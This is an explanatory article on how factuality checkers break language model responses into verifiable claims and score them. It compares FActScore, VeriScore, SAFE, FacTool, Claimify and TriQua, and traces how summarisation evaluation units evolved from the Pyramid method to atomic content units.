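# Extracting verifiable claims from language model responses by prompting, and how the definition of a claim changes across tasks

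## What is a claim, and why is a response broken into claims before it is checked?

In research on the factual accuracy of language models, a claim is a statement from a model's response that a checker judges as one unit, such as "Krakatoa erupted in 1883". A paragraph about Krakatoa usually contains many claims, some right and some wrong. Many automatic checkers therefore start by turning the response into a list of claims, a step called claim extraction, and then look for evidence on each one separately. A written rule, the claim definition, sets what counts as one claim, and researchers have written very different rules for biographies, summaries, computer programs and arithmetic.

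Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, call this procedure the dominant framework for verifying long responses. *ElementCheck* (2026) still uses four methods of this kind as baselines, though one of them, VeriFastScore, merges extraction and checking into roughly a single model pass.

### Why one verdict on a long response says little

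Suppose two models each write a short biography, and two thirds of the statements in one are right but only a tenth of those in the other. A checker that calls a text false if any statement in it is false gives both a score of zero. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce its method, which scores the two texts at 66.7% and 10.0%.

Splitting a response into sentences doesn't solve the problem, because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. About 40% of sentences did so in the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, where the average response had 7.9 sentences and 34.7 separate facts, or 4.4 facts per sentence. Other researchers had tried adding a third label, "partly supported", but Min and colleagues object that it may be subjective, leading annotators to disagree about when to use it.

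Small units also have practical advantages. A short statement can be used as a search query, unlike a 150-word biography, and checking each statement separately shows the reader where an error is.

A single verdict on the whole response is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, reports error rates for both claims and whole responses. It shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The two rates are not interchangeable, partly because the response-level rate counts only major errors.

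### From response to score, step by step

Take an invented example. A user asks a chatbot about Krakatoa and gets this answer:

> Krakatoa is a volcano in Indonesia that erupted in 1883. It lies in the Sunda Strait, east of Java. Anyone who likes volcanoes should read about it.

Extraction comes first. The extractor, usually a language model with written instructions, returns five claims:

1. Krakatoa is a volcano.
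2. Krakatoa is in Indonesia.
3. Krakatoa erupted in 1883.
4. Krakatoa lies in the Sunda Strait.
5. Krakatoa lies east of Java.

The last sentence of the answer is advice, so it yields no claim. The extractor replaced "it" with "Krakatoa" in claims 4 and 5 so that each can be used as a search query on its own.

Next the system gathers evidence for each claim. FActScore searches Wikipedia, while VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the claim as a Google query and keeps up to ten results.

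A model then compares each claim with its evidence and gives a verdict, typically "supported" or "not supported". Claims 1 to 4 pass, but claim 5 fails because the Sunda Strait is at the western end of Java. A "not supported" verdict does not necessarily mean that the evidence contradicts the claim. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, often because the results did not mention some part of the claim.

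The last step is to combine the results for each claim. Four of the five claims have support, so the answer scores 80% at the claim level, but it fails at the response level because one claim is wrong.

Checking a response claim by claim takes a lot of computation. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore extracts 23 claims from an average response of 14 sentences, using 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. That is about 60 calls and 100 seconds per response.

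### Factual precision and what it leaves out

The 80% in the example is the answer's factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims. In the notation of Min and colleagues, for a response $y$, a list $A_y$ of the atomic facts in it, and a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions fairly well. The second assumption is the hardest to accept outside that setting. In the Krakatoa answer, for example, putting the volcano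 on the wrong side of Java lowers the score exactly as much as denying that it is a volcano would.

The formula also makes truth relative to a source, so the choice of source can change the verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names Taylor Hackford as director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this fact as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the film's own page confirms it. On 786 facts, FActScore agreed 70% of the time with annotators who could search the whole internet, while a method that tried Wikipedia first and Google second agreed 89% of the time.

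Precision also doesn't account for what a response omits. The Krakatoa answer leaves out the tsunamis that killed tens of thousands of people in 1883, and its precision is still 80%. If the chatbot had written only "Krakatoa is a volcano", it would have scored 100%. Refusing to answer can also raise a model's score, because the average excludes refusals. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the biography prompts, and Min and colleagues presume that refusing the rest raised its score. They say that their metric measures precision and not recall, the share of the relevant facts that a response includes.

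A model can score higher precision by writing less. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and changed nothing else, precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. They attribute the drop to the model using up the facts it recalls reliably and moving on to ones it recalls less reliably. A four-point gap is enough to reorder models with close scores. A model can also inflate its score by padding. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human." ten times can get perfect precision, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

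The usual repair for short answers is to add a target number of claims, $K$. Song and colleagues adopt a score called F1@K from SAFE, an earlier search-based checker. With $S$ supported claims and precision $P$:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

If no claim has support, the score is zero. If $K$ is 10, the Krakatoa answer has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and a score of 0.53, while "Krakatoa is a volcano" drops from a perfect score to 0.18. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

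The weak point is $K$, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in each domain. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the behaviour of models cannot show how many facts a good answer needs. They instead extract a list of reference facts from retrieved documents and count how many the response covers. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. On LongForm, one of their three sets of prompts, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. On LongFact, another of the three, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, so the conclusion does not hold for every model and set of prompts.

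Precision figures from different checkers are hardly comparable. Jafari and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini a precision of 13.3% on biographies, using the same 183 names on which Zhao and colleagues put GPT-4o above 90%. The difference between the models is surely too small to explain that gap. A likelier cause is the evidence, since Zhao and colleagues rechecked each failed claim using Google. Rankings may change less than scores when the checker changes. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with open models, and GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, but the ten models compared stayed in the same order.

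### What makes a good claim, and a good list of claims

Every figure so far depends on a good list of claims. If the list is bad, the score is wrong even when every verdict is right. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that researchers then blame the model that wrote the response for the extractor's error. Researchers broadly agree on what requirements a claim should meet, with one exception.

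The response must **entail** the claim, meaning that if the response is true, the claim must be true as well. "The eruption of Krakatoa caused tsunamis" fails this test because the invented answer never says so. Since the statement is true, extracting it would give the chatbot credit it didn't earn. Wanner and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A bad extraction adds that he was an engineer and a dancer.

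A claim is verifiable if evidence could show it to be true or false. Opinions, fiction and advice such as "Anyone who likes volcanoes should read about Krakatoa" are not verifiable. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted such material anyway, including a comparison of betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. No search result will support that comparison, so extracting it lowers the model's score. The number of verifiable claims also depends on the kind of text. Their own extractor found 2.08 per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in stories.

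An **atomic** claim contains a single piece of information. "Krakatoa lies in the Sunda Strait, east of Java" contains two, one true and one false, so as a single claim it is judged false. Replacing claims 4 and 5 with this claim lowers the precision of the same answer from 80% to 75%.

Atomicity is the exception. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue that splitting has no clear endpoint, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, one per state, but an extractor could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Magomere and colleagues keep atomicity but consider a claim the right size if the model that will verify it handles claims of that size well. This seems more useful, though it means that nobody can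 judge a claim's size without knowing the verifier.

The extractor should **decontextualise** each claim, which means rewriting it so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Evidence about Bali could seem to confirm "It lies east of Java" even if "it" referred to somewhere else. Replacing the pronoun with a name is not always enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a statement that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Without the word "footballer", evidence about a different Ann Jansson can appear to confirm it. Adding her birth date and club would remove all doubt about who she is, but the evidence would then have to confirm those details too, and few documents will. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want to add only as much context as is needed to make the meaning clear.

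Some missing context is hard to notice in advance. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which John Smith speaks in favor of government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might show that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the checker would then call the claim false. They propose that missing context matters if adding it would change the verdict.

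**Coverage** is the share of the response's verifiable content that the whole list of claims captures. An extractor that returned only claims 1 to 4 would satisfy all the other criteria and raise the Krakatoa answer's score to 100%, because the one error would never reach the checker. Coverage differs from recall because it compares the list only with the response, so a list can have perfect coverage even if the response leaves out almost everything important.

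### FacTool and its four claim definitions

Most of this work concerns prose, much of it biographies. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, July 2023) extended the procedure beyond ordinary prose. The FacTool framework detects factual errors in four tasks: answering questions from general knowledge, generating code, solving mathematical problems and writing scientific literature reviews. It collects evidence with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, then labels each claim true or false. Like FActScore, it checks what a response contains but not what is missing, a limitation that *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes in both.

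Chern and colleagues describe every task in the same four terms. The prompt is the user's query or instruction, and the response is the text that the model generates. Evidence is any available information that bears out a claim, whether a knowledge base or a fixed rule such as those of arithmetic. A claim is a statement inferred from the response, "whose granularity is defined by a natural language text". Granularity means how finely the response is split, so this last definition deliberately fixes no size. Someone writes down what counts as one claim in the task at hand, and that text goes into a prompt for ChatGPT, which does the extracting. The four tasks get these definitions:

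| Task | Response | One claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based question answering | Long-form answer | An atomic content unit: a single atomic fact in the answer | Web search results |
| Code generation | Executable code | A whole code snippet | Python library |
| Mathematical problems | Step-by-step solution | One calculation between known numbers, together with its result | Calculator |
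| Scientific literature review | Long-form review | A tuple of paper title, year and authors | Google Scholar |

All four rows use the word "claim", but it may not mean the same thing in each, and scores from different rows may not be comparable. It is also unclear whether a written definition is enough for a language model to extract the right claims without human annotators or a specially trained extractor. Chern and colleagues compared extracted claims with human-written ones only for the kind of claim in the first row.

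## What counts as a claim in question answering?

A long answer to a factual question has no markers showing where one claim ends and the next begins, so researchers have had to decide how much of a sentence a claim should contain. They revised their definition several times between 2023 and 2026. Most revisions fixed a problem that appeared when someone applied an older definition to a new kind of text or checked the resulting claims against a new source of evidence.

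### Atomic facts and unresolved pronouns

Min and colleagues defined an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The definition doesn't require the sentence to make sense on its own. FActScore gave its extraction model one sentence of a biography at a time, without the rest of the text, so a biography of Lanny Flaherty yielded the claim "His notable film credits include The Game". FActScore then checked the claim against a single Wikipedia article chosen in advance, so there was little doubt about who "his" meant. Song and colleagues point out that a checker using Google has no such article to start from, so the claim itself has to name the actor.

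FacTool checks claims by searching the web. For question answering, it prompts ChatGPT to make each claim self-contained, replace pronouns with what they refer to, and keep each claim under 15 words. Chern and colleagues borrow their unit, the atomic content unit, from research on summarisation. The word limit seems to be a rough substitute for atomicity, since a long sentence usually holds more than one piece of information.

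The worked examples in the FacTool prompt split text into overlapping claims, which the written rule doesn't mention. One example, a news item about the tennis player Tomas Berdych, yields the claim "Tomas Berdych defeated Gael Monfis 6-1, 6-4" and the same claim with "on Saturday" added. If the day is wrong, only the second claim fails, but if the result is wrong, both do. The overlap gives partial credit to a sentence with one wrong detail, but it also counts the sentence's central fact twice.

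A short, self-contained claim can still be hard to judge. Chern and colleagues list "Fortune cookies are enjoyed by people all over the world" among FacTool's failures because the verdict depends on how one reads the claim.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, adding only a brief task description. In a separate step, a model rewrites each claim, using the whole answer to replace pronouns and vague references with names. Finally, SAFE discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.

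Song and colleagues found this slow and not very reliable. Processing 100 claims took 35 minutes with sequential GPT-4 calls. When they ran SAFE on five texts, the last step discarded 11% of 211 claims, but they judged 58% of the discarded claims to be relevant. One such claim gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, in an answer about how the most beautiful castles were decorated. Its relevance looks less clear-cut than they suggest, and five texts are a small sample.

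### Verifiable claims that keep their modifiers

Rewriting a claim does not help if it should not have been extracted. SAFE inherited the practice of extracting unverifiable material from FActScore, where it did little harm because biographies contain little such material. Song and colleagues' annotators also found trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", and claims that repeated one another. A description of Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world became four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", each adding a little to the one before.

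VeriScore's definition changes both which statements count as claims and how much each claim includes. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the modifiers (such as dates, places or relative clauses) needed to identify the people, things and events in it. This excludes opinions, advice, hypothetical cases and personal experiences. The extraction model sees the question, up to three sentences before the one it is processing, and the sentence after it, so it can resolve pronouns as it writes each claim and doesn't need SAFE's rewriting step.

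Claims that keep their modifiers are not strictly atomic, and Song and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for some statements. One of their examples is the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation.

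Three annotators compared the claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE for 120 texts of eight kinds, including biographies, forum answers and stories. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. The researchers had asked them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. To save time, the researchers also left out SAFE's relevance step. The result therefore shows that the new definition works as intended, but not whether it leads to more accurate verdicts.

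Larger claims are also harder to check. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. In samples of 200, FActScore's claims averaged 7 words, while VeriScore's claims from answers to everyday "explain this simply" questions averaged 12, though differences between the texts must explain some of that gap. Song and colleagues tested the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era, so VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported. The researchers then searched for longer but could neither confirm nor refute it.

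Song and colleagues call their definition of a claim a working definition. They cannot say for certain whether a sentence about Chuck Norris describes one state, or one event and two states, so even someone who applies the definition carefully may not know how many claims to extract.

### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

By 2025 the main requirements were familiar, but extractors still violated them. Microsoft's blog post about the Claimify method describes a simple prompt that extracted 30 claims from GPT-4o's overview of emerging markets. Some were opinions, such as "Addressing emerging market challenges requires comprehensive strategies". The list omitted the statement that some experts expected Argentine inflation to exceed 300%. The overview also said the U.N. had found that contaminated water made residents of Derna, Libya, ill, but the extracted claim was "The U.N. found contaminated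 water in Derna, Libya", which is a different finding. Another claim said that Afghanistan had faced challenges "similar to those in Libya" without saying what those were.

Metropolitansky and Larson designed Claimify to prevent such errors by giving each decision its own prompt. Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and passes each sentence, with the five before it, through three stages. The first stage also receives the five sentences that follow.

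In the selection stage, a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It can reject the sentence, keep it as it is, or rewrite it without the unverifiable part. One sentence described an explosion that can spin a neutron star at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The model removed "mind blowing" and kept the number. It rejected a sentence saying that regenerative medicine "could revolutionize" transplantation, because that is only speculation.

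In the disambiguation stage, the model checks for words whose reference is unclear, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate ambiguous grammar with the sentence "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company ...". This could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that Company A did so in renewable energy and Company B in sustainable agriculture. If, according to the context, Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces the water that farms use, the second reading is clearly right, and the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. A description of both companies as "environmental pioneers" would not resolve the ambiguity. An ambiguity counts as resolvable if a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation.

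Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence when the context does not settle which reading is correct. An extractor that picked a reading arbitrarily could give the checker a claim that the response never made, and the verdict would not measure the response's accuracy. This policy is stricter than those of earlier methods, which either ignored ambiguity or assumed that context could always resolve it. Claimify runs the selection and disambiguation prompts three times each, and a sentence goes forward only if it passes at least twice.

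Under this policy, Claimify discards the clear parts of an ambiguous sentence along with the unclear ones. The U.N. sentence ended with the phrase "highlighting the need for improved water management", and Claimify could not determine whether this was the U.N.'s conclusion or the writer's. It therefore dropped the whole sentence, including the finding that contaminated water had made many people ill, which was surely the part most worth checking.

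In the decomposition stage, the model splits what is left into self-contained claims. It puts added context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark words the model inferred, which are more likely to be wrong. In an example from Microsoft, Claimify infers too much from the sentence about Afghanistan and Sudan. It produces "Afghanistan has experienced challenges related to contaminated water". The overview described Afghanistan's challenges only as similar to Libya's, which does not imply that they included water contamination.

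### How Claimify performed

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web search results. Three annotators, one of them an author, labelled 6,490 sentences and found a verifiable claim in 63% of them. The researchers compared Claimify with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, a method that splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. All four methods used GPT-4o for extraction.

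The researchers tested entailment by prompting GPT-4o to judge whether each claim followed from its source sentence, the context and the question. They also labelled 80 claims themselves, and their labels differed from the model's on five.

To measure coverage, they broke each sentence into elements. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, that the flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes, and one unverifiable element, that it is iconic. A good list of claims includes the first two and leaves out the third. An extractor that returned only "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" would pass a test of whether it recognized the sentence as factual, but it would miss both verifiable elements.

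The test of decontextualisation assumes that missing context matters only if it changes the verdict. A model rewrites each claim with as much context as possible, and the checker retrieves evidence for both versions. The original claim usually passes if the two verdicts agree, unless they agree for the wrong reason. For example, a page about a building architect might support "Miller has been described as an architect", although the response was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

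| Method | Claims entailed | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Claims with adequate context (Google evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify's advantage is that it does well in both of the middle columns. DnD covers more of the verifiable content but also extracts most of the opinions, while VeriScore avoids nearly all the opinions but misses 44% of the verifiable content. Metropolitansky and Larson combine the two kinds of element in a single score, the macro F1. Claimify scores 83.7, and the next best method, VeriScore, scores 62.5.

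Claimify's large lead over VeriScore depends on the model. With Mistral Large as the extractor, macro F1 was 74.9 for Claimify and 74.8 for VeriScore, and with DeepSeek-V3 it was 76.7 for Claimify and 76.6 for VeriScore. On entailment, Claimify scored 95.4% against VeriScore's 80.2% with Mistral Large, but was slightly behind with DeepSeek-V3. So Claimify is the steadier of the two methods, a more modest conclusion than the GPT-4o results suggest.

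The coverage figures also don't account for claims lost when Claimify drops ambiguous sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded these sentences from the test for every method, because nobody can say which claims Claimify would have extracted from them. With GPT-4o, they were 3.2% of all sentences. Since only 63% of sentences contain a claim, the excluded sentences could be about one in twenty of those that do.

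The methods differed little in decontextualisation. Claimify led by about two points with evidence from Google, but its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant with evidence from Bing. About a fifth of each method's claims failed the test.

Removing one stage at a time showed that selection matters most. The macro F1 fell from 83.7 to 54.4 without selection and to 75.9 without disambiguation. Neither change significantly affected decontextualisation. The researchers did not measure how accurately the disambiguation stage finds ambiguity, and they used only one set of answers.

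They also describe a problem that disambiguation does not solve. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, so Claimify may keep it, but no one can check it without knowing the time period. Dropping every undated sentence would leave too little to check.

### One wrong year under three definitions

Even when a response gives a date, someone has to decide whether the date is part of the claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the number and the exclusion are right but the year is wrong, the score depends on how a claim is defined.

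VeriScore extracts one sentence and keeps its modifiers. RefChecker, a 2024 system by Hu and colleagues, writes claims as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. TriQua, a method by Liu and colleagues, writes the core statement as a triple and attaches each modifier as a qualifier.

| Definition | What the extractor returns | Score if only the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore: a sentence with its modifiers | As of 2026, the population of France, excluding overseas departments, was 64.5 million | 0 of 1 |
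| RefChecker: separate triples | (France, has population of, 64.5 million); (France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026); (France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments) | 2 of 3 |
| TriQua: a triple with qualifiers | (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year and one for the exclusion | 2 of 3 |

FacTool's written rule would not settle whether to split the sentence. The sentence has 13 words, so it could stay whole under the 15-word limit, but the Berdych example suggests that ChatGPT should split it.

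Small claims lose the context needed to check them, while larger claims are marked wrong if a single detail is wrong. RefChecker's first triple states a population without the year or any mention of the overseas departments. A source that includes those departments gives a higher number, and a checker that finds this source could reject the triple even though the response's number was right. RefChecker's score would then fall to 1 of 3. VeriScore's sentence contains everything needed to find the right evidence, but a response that gets only the year wrong scores no higher than one that also invents the number.

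TriQua and RefChecker get the same score here, but they check the claim differently. TriQua retrieves evidence for the triple and its qualifiers together, so the search query includes the year and the exclusion. It splits the fact into units only when it counts the result.

Whether 2 out of 3 is a fair score is debatable. Liu and colleagues consider a score of zero unfair because the core assertion is correct. But a population figure is true only for a particular date, so the answer misleads a reader who wanted the number for 2026. Partial credit makes more sense for a sentence such as "Apple released the product on Monday", where the event happened even if the day is wrong.

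### How TriQua works and how close it comes to human scores

A simple fact in TriQua is a triple on its own, such as (France, is located in, Europe). A complex fact adds one or more qualifiers to the triple, each with a label and a value. A qualifier can give a time, place, condition, cause, order of events or source. It may modify only the triple, never another qualifier, and an unrelated detail should become a separate fact. In "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", the year qualifies the award, and the birthplace becomes a separate fact.

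After retrieval, a model compares the whole fact with the evidence. If the evidence does not support it, the model must list every component that failed. TriQua counts the triple as one fact unit and each qualifier as another, so a fact with $m$ qualifiers has $m+1$ units. The score for a response is:

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported fact units}}{\text{total number of fact units}}$$

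Repeated units count only once. TriQua may extract two facts, each with the club as a qualifier, from a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two competitions there. That makes four units but only three pieces of information, because the club appears twice.

Equal weights can produce odd results. If the population of France were wrong but the year and exclusion were right, the checking model might list only the number as an error. TriQua would again give 2 of 3, the same score as for a wrong year, even though the main statement is false. RefChecker would probably give 0 of 3, since all its triples include the number.

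Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data, in which human annotators had already labelled each atomic fact. The target was the share of facts they marked as supported. All three methods used the same Wikipedia articles, and the researchers repeated the test with five open-weight models. The table gives the range of results across those models. Pearson's correlation ($r$) measures how closely a method's scores rise and fall with the human scores, and the mean absolute error is the average gap between them on a scale from 0 to 1.

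| Method | Correlation with human scores | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 0.079–0.085 |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 0.087–0.090 |
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 0.085–0.101 |

TriQua had the lowest error with every model, but its error was only 4–10% lower than VeriScore's, a difference of less than one percentage point of factual precision. RefChecker ranked the biographies slightly more accurately than TriQua with three of the five models.

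The comparison also favours finer counting because the human scores come from FActScore's atomic facts. Liu and colleagues ran a version of TriQua that scored each fact as a whole, qualifiers included, and its error was higher than VeriScore's with all five models. TriQua's lead over VeriScore therefore comes from partial credit rather than from the triples alone. Biographies also suit triples, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because most sentences in them are about a named person.

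Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on less formulaic text, using 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact prompts on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. Another model, acting as judge, rated 98.5% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the source, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's claims and 92.9% of RefChecker's triples. But VeriScore was better at decontextualisation, with 98.0% of its claims self-contained, compared with 95.4% for TriQua. Liu and colleagues suspect that VeriScore sometimes achieves this by adding context that the source does not contain. A second judge model gave the same order on both measures.

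Splitting may not be worthwhile when the text is already short. Liu and colleagues also used CLEARFACTS, a benchmark of single claims that come with their evidence, so the checker does not have to search. With each of the five models, asking the model to judge the whole claim beat all three extraction methods overall, and it beat TriQua by 0.3 to 4.1 points of F1. TriQua rejects a claim if any component fails, so it rejected more claims that the benchmark labels as supported.

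Liu and colleagues examined 50 of these rejections and attributed 20 to TriQua being too strict or misreading the evidence. In another 23, the claim itself had a flaw that the check of the whole claim had missed, such as an exaggeration or an unsupported modifier.

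## What counts as a claim in summarisation?

FacTool borrowed its unit for question answering from research on summarisation. Researchers there used it to measure how much of a human-written summary a machine's summary included, not to find false statements.

### Important content and supported content

Suppose an article reports that the volcano Krakatoa erupted in 1883 and caused tsunamis that killed tens of thousands of people, but doesn't give its location. An editor's summary has three units of content: the eruption, the tsunamis and the deaths. A model writes the summary "Krakatoa, a volcano in the Sunda Strait, erupted in 1883."

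To measure recall, a checker looks for the units from the editor's summary (the reference summary) in the model's summary. Only the eruption appears there, so recall is one in three. To measure precision, the checker looks for the units from the model's summary in the article. The article supports the claims that Krakatoa is a volcano and that it erupted in 1883, but not that it lies in the Sunda Strait, so precision is two in three.

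The location, the Sunda Strait, fails even though it is true. Researchers call this kind of precision faithfulness, and it is stricter about true additions than the web-based checks used in question answering. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, count any fact that the given text doesn't entail as a hallucination, even a correct one. This rule suits a reader who wants to know what the article says. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a looser rule, checking claims against web pages as well as the source, so the location could pass.

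Recall can be measured without a reference summary. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from the article and checks whether the summary supports them. But a good summary leaves out most of an article, so a low score may not mean the summary is bad. The number of claims also depends on the extractor. Gemma-27b extracted 14 claims per article on average, and GPT-4o extracted 22.

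### The Pyramid method

In the early 2000s, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), which evaluated summarisation systems, scored each summary against a single human-written one. Nenkova and Passonneau (*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, 2004) objected that people write different but equally good summaries of the same documents. Under DUC's scoring, some human summaries got as little as 0.1 while some machine summaries reached 0.5. Their Pyramid method instead compares several reference summaries to decide what counts as a unit and how much weight it gets.

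"Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization: The Pyramid Method" calls its unit a Summarization Content Unit. The unit is no bigger than a clause, but the paper deliberately doesn't define it by meaning or grammar. Instead, annotators find the units by comparing summaries. In one example, four people summarised articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three also gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit has a weight of 3. The date is a separate unit because one writer left it out, though someone reading only "Two Libyan suspects were indicted in 1991" might have seen a single fact.

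The units therefore depend on which summaries the annotators have. Four 100-word summaries gave 34 to 40 units, and ten gave about 60. Nenkova and Passonneau accept this because they don't believe a text's content has one correct representation.

To score a new summary with $X$ units, the method adds up their weights to get $D$ and divides by the highest total that any $X$ units in the pyramid could reach:

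$$P = \frac{D}{\text{Max}}$$

Suppose the pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible four-unit summary contains both units of weight 4 and two of weight 3, for a total of 14. A summary with one unit each of weights 4, 3 and 1, plus one that no reference contains, has a total of 8, so it scores 8/14, or 0.57. The unit that no reference contains adds nothing to the total, whether it is accurate or invented.

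Researchers usually describe the Pyramid as a measure of recall, but this formula measures recall only if summaries have similar lengths. A summary with a single unit of weight 4 would score 1.

Pyramids rank summaries much more reliably when they are built from several reference summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau ranked sets of five summaries using pyramids built from different numbers of references, then compared the results with rankings from a nine-reference pyramid. The average rank correlation was 0.41 with one reference and 0.87 with four. They recommend using four or five references.

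### From LitePyramid to the atomic content unit

Building a pyramid takes trained annotators a long time. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) gave the work to crowd workers instead. Two workers read each reference summary and each wrote eight brief statements, with one fact per statement. The researchers removed duplicates and sampled 32 statements per topic. Five workers then judged whether a system's summary implied each statement, and the researchers took the majority answer.

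This method, LitePyramid, doesn't merge or weight matching statements from different references, because anything several references mention is already more likely to be sampled. A unit is now a sentence that one person writes after reading one summary, rather than the result of comparing several. Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, later used an entailment model instead of workers to judge the summaries.

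Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) wanted a smaller unit than LitePyramid's, so in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* they introduced the atomic content unit (ACU). An ACU contains one atomic fact and only the other information needed to understand it. They consider a fact atomic if splitting it further would not make the annotators' task less ambiguous. They used ACUs to build RoSE, a benchmark of human judgments about summaries.

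In the first step, ACU writing, an annotator goes through the reference summary sentence by sentence. The annotator writes one unit for the main information about the subject of the main clause, then one for each additional fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as needed. For example, a three-sentence reference about a collision between the footballers David Ospina and Oscar has nine units, including "David Ospina is a goalkeeper" and "The clash occurred inside the box".

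In the second step, ACU matching, crowd workers see the units, a system's summary and the reference summary for context, and mark whether each unit is present in the system's summary. In the football example, a summary by BRIO, a model trained for summarisation, scored 0.77, or seven of the nine units. GPT-3's summary scored 0.33. It included a sentence about television pundits who thought the collision deserved a penalty, which the reference doesn't mention. Raters who compared the summaries with the article instead of the reference preferred GPT-3's, by 4.00 to 3.33 on a five-point scale.

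For a summary $s$ and a set of units $\mathcal{A}$, of which the summary matches the subset $\mathcal{A}_s$, the score is the share matched:

$$f(s, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

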